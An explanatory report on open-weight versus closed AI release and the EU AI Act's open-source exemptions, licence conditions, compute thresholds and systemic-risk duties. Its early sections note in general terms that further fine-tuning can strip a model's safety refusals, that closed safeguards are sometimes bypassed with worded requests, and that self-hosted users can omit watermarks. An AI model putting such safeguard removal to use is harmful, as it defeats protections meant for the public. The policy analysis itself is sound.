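# Open-source exemptions in AI law and credit for closed release

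## What are open and closed release, and why would a law treat them differently?

Some AI developers release their models openly, for anyone to download. Others keep their models closed, running them on their own servers and letting customers use them over the internet. Governments that oversee the most capable models have to decide whether developers' obligations should depend on this difference, and two of the largest have gone in opposite directions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House showed companies a voluntary programme for testing advanced models before release, which covered only closed models. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials were considering whether to add open models later.

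Under the European Union's AI Act, the developer of an openly licensed model is exempt from some paperwork unless the model is powerful enough to count as a "systemic risk". An open licence does not exempt the developer of such a model from the Act's heaviest duties, according to recital 104, an explanatory paragraph of the Act. A very capable downloadable model therefore fell outside the American tests but under the full European rules. What a developer hands over when it publishes a model helps explain how both positions can have reasons behind them.

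### Weights and fine-tuning

An AI model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long series of calculations. The model's weights are the numbers that determine how those calculations come out. The developer's software adjusts them during training, using a huge collection of examples. Because the weights contain what the model has learned, a person who has them can run, copy and modify the model without the developer's help.

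A model's weights are expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to copy. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts. Meta's Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights, which fit on a USB stick.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of new examples. A hospital might use its own medical notes, or a university might use text in a language the original training data barely covered. In a 2024 report on open weights, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found that such customisation typically takes much less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. The agency also listed changes that need no new data, such as storing the weights as less precise numbers so the model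 runs on cheaper machines, or merging several models into one.

The ease of fine-tuning matters for safety because developers use much the same process to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. The refusals are stored in the weights, so more fine-tuning can remove them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for harmless purposes, and standard tests often failed to catch the change.

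### From internal use to full publication

A developer can keep a model inside the company, let anyone download it, or choose one of several options in between. Solaiman (2023) sorted the generative AI systems of 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar scale with seven levels. The table below draws on both and adds tiered access, in which vetted users get capabilities that the public does not.

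| Release mode | What outsiders can do | Who has the weights | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing directly | Developer | Flamingo (Google) |
| Tiered access | Use the model if the developer has approved them | Developer | Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) |
| Hosted application | Use the model through one app or website | Developer | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
| API | Connect their own software to the model | Developer | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
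| API with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, on the developer's terms | Developer | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download, run and modify the model | Anyone | DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Also study how the developer trained it, within the licence | Anyone | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | The same, without use restrictions | Anyone | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

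Closed release, in the sense that matters for law, means offering a model only through a service that keeps the weights on the developer's computers. Customers may reach the model through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the developer's computers and get outputs back. If the developer offers fine-tuning through the API, the customer supplies the examples, but the altered copy of the model stays with the developer.

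Tiered access is a form of closed release in which only selected users can use the model. In September 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as available only to a set of US organisations, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Developers can also widen access over time. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, smallest first, and studied the model with outside partners in the meantime. Stability AI planned something similar in 2022 for its image generator Stable Diffusion, which it at first only hosted, but the weights leaked 12 days later. Developers sometimes let only approved researchers download the weights, but Solaiman considers this unreliable because recipients can pass the files on.

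Given all these options, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger and colleagues, 2023) calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy. That is an accurate description of what developers do, but the step from offering a model through an API to letting people download it matters more to a legislator than the other steps. A developer can tighten or loosen access to a model before it is downloaded, but not afterwards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, treats this irreversibility as a defining feature of open-weight risk, since a company can open a closed model later but nobody can close it again.

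### Open weights and open source

News reports and politicians often use "open source" for any model that people can download. Most such models are only open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the weights but not the training data or training code. Outsiders can run and change these models but can't rebuild them from scratch. The licence may also carry conditions. Meta restricts how its Llama models can be used, which is one reason the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not class them as open source.

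An open-source model is an open-weight model whose licence also lets people use, modify and redistribute it freely. Specialists disagree about how much else the developer must publish for a model to count as open source. Under recital 102 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online guide, a model counts as highly transparent and open if it has a free and open-source licence and the developer publishes its weights and information on its architecture and use. The developer does not have to publish the training data to meet this standard.

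Eligibility for the EU's open-source exemption depends on the licence, so a model can be on thousands of private computers and still not qualify. Risk depends much more on whether people can download the weights, because a licence does not physically prevent misuse. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta's models, which Chinese researchers allegedly put to military use although the licence forbade it.

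### What the developer loses and what outsiders gain

A developer that keeps the weights to itself controls access to the model. It can record requests, look for patterns of abuse, and slow down or ban customers who cause trouble. Toby Shevlane, a researcher who studied AI deployment at Oxford, named this arrangement "structured access"; *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises its purpose as letting the developer enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access. The developer can also fix a fault for every customer at once by updating the model on its servers. If the fault is too serious to fix, it can withdraw the model.

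Once a developer publishes the weights, it loses this control over the published copies. It can issue a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it. It can ask hosting sites such as Hugging Face to take the files down, which will stop many casual users but not a determined one who already has a copy or knows somebody who does. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to each other, so there was no central copy to remove. Tse and colleagues identify another loss, which affects the public more than the developer. A company that runs its own service can attach a hidden mark to whatever the model generates, but people who run the model themselves can leave the mark out.

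This contrast is not absolute. People do bypass closed models' safeguards, sometimes with just a cleverly worded request. Very large open models need more computing power than most individuals own. NTIA pointed out that their users are likely to rent space in commercial data centres, where legal measures such as takedown requests are more likely to work than against a small model on a laptop.

Releasing a model's weights gives outsiders abilities that no API fully provides. Researchers who run the model on their own machines can trace which internal patterns produce a given answer and check the developer's claims about the model. Security teams can attack it with the same tools that criminals would have. Companies and public bodies can adapt it to a task or language that the developer had no commercial reason to serve. A bank or hospital can use it without sending confidential records to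 another company, and a user without reliable internet can run it offline.

A user who has a copy of the model can also keep running it if the developer raises its prices, drops the model or goes out of business. Other companies can host the same model for customers, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that competition among them pushes the price down towards the cost of computing.

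The benefits and losses of open release have the same causes. Because the developer can't see how the model is used, a hospital can keep its records private, but the developer also can't spot a criminal at work. Users don't risk being cut off, because the developer has no way to cut off anyone, including people who misuse the model. A lawmaker can't require the benefits without the losses, but can decide which developers to burden and how heavily.

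### Designation and duties

Laws on advanced AI usually work in two steps. The first is designation, which determines whether the law covers a model or its developer, or whether either belongs in a class with heavier obligations. The second is to impose duties on the developer, such as writing documentation, testing for dangerous capabilities or reporting accidents.

Many laws base designation on a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training. Computation is measured in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. It is a rough proxy for how capable a model is, and it is practical for lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before anyone tests the model, or even before training begins.

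The EU uses two thresholds for the amount of computation used to train a model. Its guidelines generally treat a model as "general-purpose", meaning able to perform a wide range of tasks, if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, audio, images or video, according to *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, by the digital-policy project CADE. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model presents a systemic risk, which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The developer can contest this presumption, as the law firm DLA Piper explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

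Neither number depends on how the developer releases the model. The Act applies once a developer places a model on the EU market, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts offering it through a download, an API or a cloud service as doing so. A model that a company uses only internally can also count as placed on the market if the company needs it to provide a product or service to others.

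A law can consider release mode when it designates the models it covers or when it sets their developers' duties. This explains part of the difference between the American and EU approaches. The American testing programme defined covered models as closed ones, which excluded open models however capable they were. Under the EU's Act, an open-source model is still a general-purpose model, but its developer has fewer duties.

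### Three legal designs

A law can favour open release, favour closed release or take no account of the difference.

An open-source exemption removes some duties for developers who release their models openly. Open models support research, innovation and economic growth, and paperwork could discourage people from publishing them. Publication also reveals some of the information that transparency duties are meant to obtain.

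A credit for closed release lowers a designation or removes duties because the developer offers the model only as a controlled service. A developer that keeps the weights can detect and stop abuse, so the same capability should pose less risk in a controlled service than in a public download. Tse and colleagues write that closed models can tolerate higher risk thresholds because safeguards and access limits reduce some of the danger. So far, these credits exist mostly in proposals.

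A release-neutral law imposes the same duties whether or not the weights are public. A model that can help someone break into a computer network has that ability whether its release is open or closed, so its developer should have to test for that ability in either case. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

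A single law can treat open-source models differently at different levels of capability. The EU's AI Act exempts them from some duties, but only below the systemic-risk line.

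## What does the EU AI Act exempt open-source models from, and which models qualify?

The AI Act contains four open-source exemptions, which differ considerably in value. Article 2(12) covers finished AI systems, and Article 25(4) covers components that go into other companies' systems. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) cover general-purpose models and matter most to the companies that train them. A developer that qualifies is excused from two sets of documentation that the Act otherwise requires and, if it is outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

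The Act's binding rules are in its articles. The recitals before them give the legislators' reasons, and courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty on its own. Developers of general-purpose models also consult the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks before those developers' duties began. *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, describes the guidelines as non-binding but adds that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

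### Systems and components

Under the Act, a model is one part of an AI system, which is the product people use. A chatbot, for example, is a system that contains a language model, a web page, stored instructions and filters.

Article 2(12) of the Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, with three exceptions. The Act still applies to systems marketed for a high-risk purpose, such as screening job applicants, and to systems that fall under the banned practices in Article 5. It also applies to systems covered by Article 50, which requires developers to tell people when they are talking to a machine and to mark synthetic images, sound and text.

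The law firm Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) concludes that the exemption has little practical effect, because most of the Act's duties apply to the systems it excludes. For example, an open-source spam filter is exempt, but its developer would have had very few duties anyway. One of those is to promote "AI literacy" among staff, and legislators weakened that duty for everyone in 2026.

The exemption does help people who publish tools without a particular use in mind. Whether a system is high-risk often depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines by what the developer states in its instructions, marketing and documentation (Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If someone publishes a general text-sorting program and a software company later turns it into a recruitment tool, the high-risk duties fall on the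 company, because the publisher did not put a recruitment tool on the market.

Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system must sign a written agreement with each company that supplies a part of it, so that the provider gets the information and technical access it needs to comply. The article exempts people who offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence, because a volunteer who maintains a free software library could hardly sign agreements with every company that downloads it. The European Commission's *Recital 89* page shows that legislators still wanted these developers to be encouraged to publish model cards and data sheets, which are short standard descriptions of a model or dataset.

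General-purpose models do not get this relief. The developer of a qualifying open model does not have to write documentation for companies that build on it, but if one of those companies builds a high-risk system, Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between that company and the developer. The article does not specify how this should work when the company downloaded the model without contacting the developer.

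### Duties for general-purpose models

Article 53 places four main duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually its developer. Article 54 adds a fifth for providers outside the EU. The table shows which of these duties still apply to a qualifying open-source developer whose model is not a systemic risk.

| Duty | What it involves | Does a qualifying open-source developer owe it? |
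|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, Article 53(1)(a) | Keeping a record of how the developer trained and tested the model, with the results, for authorities that ask for it | No |
| Information for downstream providers, Article 53(1)(b) | Explaining the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build it into their systems | No |
| Authorised representative, Article 54 | Appointing someone in the EU to deal with the authorities | No |
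| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Having a policy for following EU copyright law, including respecting owners who opt out of data mining | Yes |
| Training-content summary, Article 53(1)(d) | Publishing a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content on an official template | Yes |
| Cooperation, Article 53(3) | Working with the Commission and national authorities as necessary | Yes |

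The first five duties in the table and the duty to cooperate have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask developers for information and run its own tests on their models, and Article 53(2) does not exempt open-source developers from either power.

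The exemption mainly saves a small European laboratory the cost of writing and updating the documentation. It also saves American and Chinese developers the cost of a representative. Article 54 requires that representative to end the arrangement and inform the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, if it believes the developer is breaking the Act. Where the exemption applies, the authorities have no such contact inside the EU.

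Recital 102 justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models support innovation and are transparent. The transparency argument doesn't extend to training data, because a person who downloads a model can't tell from the weights which books or websites the developer copied, or whether it respected an author's refusal to have their work used. For this reason, Recital 104 keeps the requirements that developers of open models have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content.

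### How the exemption entered the Act

The Commission's original proposal, in April 2021, had no open-source exemption. The European Parliament added one for open-source components to its negotiating position in June 2023, but the exemption didn't cover foundation models, which the Act now calls general-purpose models. A month later, GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and several other organisations published a joint paper asking for rules that suited open development, including lighter duties for open foundation models. That autumn, the French, German and Italian governments went further and opposed binding rules for all foundation models. The French company Mistral, which publishes the weights of many of its models, was among the companies lobbying for lighter rules. The December 2023 compromise kept binding rules but partially exempted open models below the systemic-risk threshold.

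Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* welcomes the Act's recognition of open source but warns that the exemptions "are not blank cheques". To qualify, a developer has to meet conditions on its licence, what it publishes and how it makes money.

### What the licence must allow

Article 53(2), on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, exempts developers only if they release the model under a free and open-source licence that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute it.

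The European Commission interprets access to mean that anyone may get the model without payment or other restrictions. A developer may check users' identities for safety or security but must not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. Modification means that anyone may alter the model freely. Distribution means that anyone may pass it on, usually if they credit the original developer and keep its copyright notice.

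The right to use the model is harder to define. The Commission's general rule is that a licence may restrict use only to ensure credit or to make people share the model on the same or comparable terms. But the Commission also allows developers to restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate and based on objective criteria that do not single out particular users. A ban on using a model to design weapons would probably be allowed. A broad ban on "harmful" or "unethical" uses is a harder case, because the developer could interpret it in its own favour.

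This makes the Commission's test looser in one respect than the usual definition of open-source software. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains that definition, rejects licences that exclude particular fields of use, even dangerous ones.

### What the developer must publish

Besides the weights and a description of the architecture, the developer must publish information on the model's use. The Commission expects this information to cover at least the kinds of input and output the model handles, its capabilities and its limitations. It should also explain the tools, infrastructure and settings another company needs to build the model into a product.

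A good model card could satisfy most of these requirements. The developer can keep the training data, the training code and its full test results private.

### How the developer may make money

The condition that a component not be monetised has a weaker legal footing than the others, because it comes from recital 103 and does not appear in Article 53(2). The recital excludes components that are provided "against a price or otherwise monetised". According to the European Commission's *Recital 103* page, monetisation includes selling technical support or other services related to the component, and using personal data for most purposes. Transactions between microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €2 million, do not count as monetisation.

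The recital, read literally, would exclude almost every company that makes money from open models, since most of them sell support, hosting or another related service. The Commission's guidelines are more generous and allow a developer to sell optional support, extra tools or a premium version with advanced features, provided that people can use the open model freely without buying anything. A model does not qualify if users must buy support to get access, or if it is available only on the developer's own website and the developer charges for it or shows advertisements.

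The guidelines are stricter than Recital 103 on personal data. The recital permits a developer to use personal data to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The guidelines mention only security, and they rule out any commercial gain. A company that relies on the recital's wider wording could end up in a dispute with the Commission. The Commission's position favors companies that sell support, but they might still lose in court.

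The Act also applies a commercial test before the exemption becomes relevant. A developer makes a model available on the market only if it supplies the model in the course of a commercial activity, even if the model is free. A hobbyist who posts a model with no business purpose may therefore owe none of these duties, even without the exemption. The exemption is most useful to organisations that act commercially but give the model away.

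### Four licences

MIT and Apache 2.0 are widely used permissive licences that let people do almost anything with the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. A model under either one passes the licence test. Its developer must still publish the required information, and the model doesn't qualify for the exemption if the developer charges for the download.

According to the Commission, a licence that restricts use to research or non-commercial purposes does not qualify for the exemption. A university that publishes its weights under such a licence must write the documentation, even though its model earns nothing and anyone can inspect it. The university's model may still fall outside the Act under Article 2(6), which excludes models that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research. That exclusion depends on the model's actual purpose, so a company can't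 obtain it just by writing "research only" in a licence.

**A licence with a cap on user numbers.** Meta's Llama licences require a company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission. The Commission's guidelines disqualify licences that restrict use based on the number of users. The cap matters even though only a handful of companies are large enough to reach it, because the test concerns the rights the licence gives everyone. A licence that only required very large companies to display the model's name would be harder to classify, since the Commission accepts requirements to give credit.

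A company that offers a free model and a paid service can qualify for the exemptions only if users can do without the service. A company that publishes its weights under Apache 2.0 and also sells access to the same model through its own API appears to qualify, because customers can run the model themselves. It would not qualify if the downloaded model worked only with a paid security service, or if academics could use it for free while businesses had to pay.

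### Modified copies

People who download an open model often fine-tune it and publish the result. The European Commission treats them as new providers, with duties for the modified version, only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, it checks whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

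Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than that, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold. A hospital that adapts an open model to its medical notes will therefore not usually become a provider, whatever licence it chooses for its own version. If its modification did reach the threshold, the hospital's duties would cover only that modification. Its copyright policy, for example, would apply to the new training data but not to the original developer's data.

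A developer that uploads a model to a site such as Hugging Face remains responsible for it as the provider. When a group builds a model together, the coordinator is usually the provider, though the Commission decides case by case. A developer outside Europe may be able to avoid the Act by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. A licence with that exclusion would fail the open-source test, but the developer would no longer need the exemption. If a company still built the model into a product for the EU market, that company would become the model's provider.

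### Earlier models in software law

Two other EU laws from 2024 also exempt free and open-source software unless it is supplied commercially. The Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products, does not cover such software if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Supply is commercial if the supplier charges a price or requires personal data for purposes other than improving security, compatibility or interoperability, a test worded almost the same way in the AI Act's recital 103. If a manufacturer builds free software into a product it sells, the manufacturer is liable for defects in that software, rather than the volunteer who wrote it. The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for software and connected devices, likewise applies to open-source software only when it is supplied commercially. Paid support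 can count as commercial if it brings in more than it costs to provide. That law also creates lighter duties, without fines, for foundations and other "stewards" that support open-source software used by businesses. The AI Act is more favourable to companies than either law, because a developer can act commercially and still keep its exemption if it does not monetise the model.

### Too easy to claim, or too hard?

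"Openwashing" is a common name for claiming credit for openness while withholding what outsiders would need to check or rebuild a model. *Open Source and AI*, by the French open-source consultancy inno3, criticises the AI Act for taking a narrow view of what open source means in AI. A company can satisfy Article 53(2) while keeping its training data and code secret. The Open Source Initiative's October 2024 definition of open-source AI also requires the training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

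This criticism is strongest for technical documentation. Legislators argued that open models are already transparent, but weights reveal little about how the developer trained and tested the model, which is what the documentation covers. Outsiders can test a model they have downloaded, but they can't easily discover which tests the developer ran before release, or which problems it found and accepted. A closed competitor has to document this for the authorities. An open-source developer doesn't, even if its model card is thin.

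The public loses less than this comparison suggests, because the closed competitor gives its documentation to the authorities, not to the public. Open-source developers must also publish the same summary of training content as their competitors. This summary is the closest the Act gets to addressing the complaint about secret data, although nobody could rebuild a model from it.

The Commission's guidelines name the licence restrictions that disqualify a model from the exemption, so a company can no longer claim it just because the model is free to download. Publishing weights without usable instructions doesn't qualify either. The guidelines don't require developers to publish training data or test results, and couldn't properly do so, because Article 53(2) specifies what a developer must publish and guidelines can't add to it. A company whose model fails the test can still advertise it as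 open source, but has to complete more paperwork.

Other critics complain instead that the definition is so strict that it excludes most of the open-weight models people use. How true this is depends on which models one counts. Llama fails the licence test because of its user cap, but DeepSeek R1 passes it because it has an MIT licence. Models released under a company's own licence are the most likely to fail.

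The complaint is fair in one respect. If a company publishes its weights and a full description of its architecture, researchers learn just as much about the model whether or not the licence excludes a few giant competitors, so the transparency argument for the exemption would apply in both cases. The innovation argument is weaker for a custom licence, because a start-up that builds on the model could lose its rights as it grows, and other developers can't freely combine the model with their own work.

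The guidelines partly address this complaint by allowing identity checks, narrow safety restrictions and optional paid services. They still exclude models with research-only licences or user caps, which seems defensible because little is at stake below the systemic-risk threshold. A company whose model doesn't qualify can still publish it, and can usually make it qualify by choosing a standard licence. The people with the best reason to object are small research groups that want to forbid commercial use and have nobody to write the documentation.

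### The 2026 amendments

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the AI Act to simplify it, but leaves Articles 2(12), 53 and 54 unchanged. The conditions for general-purpose models are therefore the same as in 2024.

The version of Article 25(4) in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, adds AI models to the list of things that require a written agreement between a supplier and the provider of a high-risk system. The wording of the paragraph's open-source exemption hasn't changed. Someone who publishes a specialised open-source model, such as one that reads X-rays, is probably still exempt, because recital 103 counts models as components, which the exemption covers, and Article 25(4) excludes only general-purpose ones.

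The Omnibus also added breaches of Article 25(4) to the list of offences that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, so the exemption is now worth more. The obligation will not start until December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others, because the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

The change to Article 5 has the most immediate effect on open-source developers. Since 2 December 2026 the article has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Open-source systems are not exempt. A developer that did not intend this use breaks the rule only if people can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable safeguards.

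The meaning of "significant technical modification" will matter a great deal for open image generators, because users can retrain them to remove safeguards. The Omnibus does not specify how much retraining counts as significant. Under Recital 12 of the European Parliament and Council text, the steps a developer must take after someone gets round its safeguards depend partly on how it released the system, with open-source release given as an example. A developer that can't recall or update other people's copies may therefore have less to do after release than one that runs its own service, but both need reasonable safeguards from the start. The bans apply to AI systems, so it is somewhat unclear whether they cover a developer that publishes only a model's weights and no working product.

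## Why does the EU exemption end for systemic-risk models, and what applies then?

The developer of an open-source model loses the exemptions in Articles 53(2) and 54(6) once the model counts as a general-purpose model "with systemic risk". The developer must write the same documentation as a closed competitor and, if it is outside the EU, appoint a representative there. Article 55 also requires it to test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission expects these developers to address dangers such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

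Article 55 has the same wording for open and closed models, but a developer can carry out some of the required duties only while it controls the weights. In practice, the article therefore requires different things of a company that publishes its weights.

### How a model gets the designation

Under Article 51, a model counts as a systemic-risk model if it has "high-impact capabilities" (European Commission, *Article 51*). Recital 111 describes these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models (European Commission, *Recital 111*). The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.

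A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, but can argue that the model should not be designated as a systemic-risk model.

Researchers usually estimate the computation behind a language model with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model reads during training. For each token, every active parameter is used in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more when the training software calculates how to adjust the weights.

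Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹³), or 1.2 × 10²⁵, operations. This is above the 10²⁵ threshold, so the developer loses the exemption. With 20 trillion tokens the total is 6 × 10²⁴, and the developer keeps the exemption if the model's licence qualifies and the Commission does not designate the model as posing systemic risk. The model would cross the threshold at about 33 trillion tokens.

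The formula gives a minimum because, under Recital 111, the total also includes computation used for later fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data. A developer that finishes its main training run just below the threshold may therefore cross it before release.

The word "active" matters because many large models now use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's parts. The table below takes its parameter counts and scores from Tom's Hardware's *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, which reported results from the testing company Artificial Analysis in October 2026. The last column uses the formula to calculate how much training text each model would need to reach 10²⁵ operations, which may differ from the amount its developer used.

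| Model | Active parameters | Intelligence index score | Tokens needed to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 42 billion | 46 | 40 trillion |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3 | 40 billion | 45 | 42 trillion |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 44 | 16 trillion |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3-Flash | 18 billion | 42 | 93 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16 billion | 39 | 104 trillion |
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | 49–52 billion | 38 | 32–34 trillion |

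GLM-5.3-Flash scores higher than Mistral Large 4 but would need almost three times as much training text to trigger the presumption. A developer that trains more efficiently can therefore keep the exemption while a competitor with a weaker model loses it. Article 51(3) lets the Commission address this by changing the threshold or adding benchmarks. Until it does, it can designate efficient models one by one.

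### Which criteria depend on release mode

When the Commission itself designates a model, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. They include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the computation used, the kinds of input and output, test results, autonomy, access to tools, and the model's reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The number of registered end-users is a separate criterion.

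A model's parameters, data and computation stay the same however the developer releases it, but the number of registered users can change. A company that runs its own service can count its accounts, but people who download a model need not register with anyone, so 50,000 European companies could use an open model that has no registered users. Download counts are a poor substitute, because one hosting company can serve thousands of customers from one download, while an automated system may fetch the same files every day.

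Read literally, the registration criteria make it easier for open models to avoid designation. But the underlying criterion is reach, and the 10,000-user threshold only creates a presumption of it, so the Commission could rely on other evidence that a model is widely used. Its Joint Research Centre has published an outside study of reach, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025).

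Access to tools has the opposite effect. A hosted model can use only the tools that the developer or its customers connect through the service, under the developer's rules. People who download a model can connect it to any tools they like and run as many copies as their computers can handle.

Recital 111 also states that thresholds could take account of how a developer will place its model on the market. The Commission might therefore be able to set different thresholds for downloadable and hosted models without legislators having to amend the Act. So far there is only one threshold, and it does not depend on how a model is released.

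### A biology model outside the rules

Some models are not assessed under Annex XIII because they are not "general-purpose". *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) discusses whether this is true of ESM3, a family of protein-design models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user enters part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The 7-billion and 98-billion versions are available only through an API with safety filters.

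Qureshi and colleagues compared ESM3's abilities with seven steps an attacker would have to complete to use a biological weapon. They judged that the model could make four of them easier: designing the agent, building it, turning it into a weapon and learning from tests. The ratings are subjective and based on the model's documentation, and other researchers think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk.

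Their legal argument is stronger. Article 51 covers only general-purpose models, which need "significant generality", and the Act does not settle whether a wide range of tasks within one science is enough. Recital 98 supports including ESM3, because it treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general. The Commission's guidelines support excluding it, because ESM3 produces proteins and the guidelines require a model to be able to generate language, or images and video from text. They also give models of physical systems as an example of what falls outside. Yet Annex XIII names biological sequences as a type of input and output that can count towards designation, so the legislators evidently had such models in mind. On the Commission's reading, most of these models would not count as general-purpose, so that criterion would never be applied to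 them.

The paper overstates the training computation of the smallest ESM3 model. It gives 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations, about ten times the guidelines' 10²³ threshold for general-purpose models, but training 1.4 billion parameters on the 771 billion tokens it reports takes only about 6.5 × 10²¹. The larger figure probably belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version. The smallest model, which is the downloadable one, would then fail the guidelines' computation test as well as the language test.

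Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission could interpret "generality" more broadly and designate ESM3 directly, or drop the language requirement from its guidelines. Dropping that requirement would probably not be enough to cover the version of ESM3 that anyone can download. They also propose amending Article 51 so that the Commission can designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, general-purpose or not. This would work but require new legislation. Another option is to add biological models to the EU's export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, though that would do little about misuse inside the EU.

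None of this has to do with the open-source exemption. A closed ESM3 would escape Article 55 too.

### Why an open licence stops being enough

Legislators exempted open models below the systemic-risk threshold partly because those models are transparent. Under recital 104, transparency and an open licence are not sufficient reason to exempt a systemic-risk model from the Act's obligations. Publishing a model's weights helps outsiders study a dangerous capability, but it also lets anyone use that capability.

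Recital 110 links systemic risk to a model's capability and reach, and also to its release strategy and the possibility of removing its safeguards, as Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* notes. The last two are reasons to worry more about a model that anyone can download and retrain. The Act only ends the exemption for open models with systemic risk, and doesn't impose extra duties on them for being open.

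According to recital 112, early notification is especially important for models that developers plan to release as open source, because compliance may be harder to ensure after release. If the AI Office learns of such a model during training, it can ask questions early enough for the answers to affect the decision to publish.

An open-source developer's duties increase more at the threshold than a closed developer's. The closed developer already has its documentation and representative, so it takes on only the Article 55 duties, while the open-source developer must take on all of these at once. Open-source developers can fairly complain about the larger increase, but paperwork is a small expense for a company that can afford 10²⁵ operations of training compute. The Article 55 duties could be a much greater burden, because they may prevent the company from publishing the weights at all.

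### Testing and reducing risk before release

Article 55 is short, and most developers look for details in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). Independent experts led the drafting of its safety and security chapter. The Code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

Article 55 first requires providers to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to get harmful results. The Code requires signatories to complete a full risk assessment before placing the model on the market. For an open model, this is the last assessment that can affect the copies people download.

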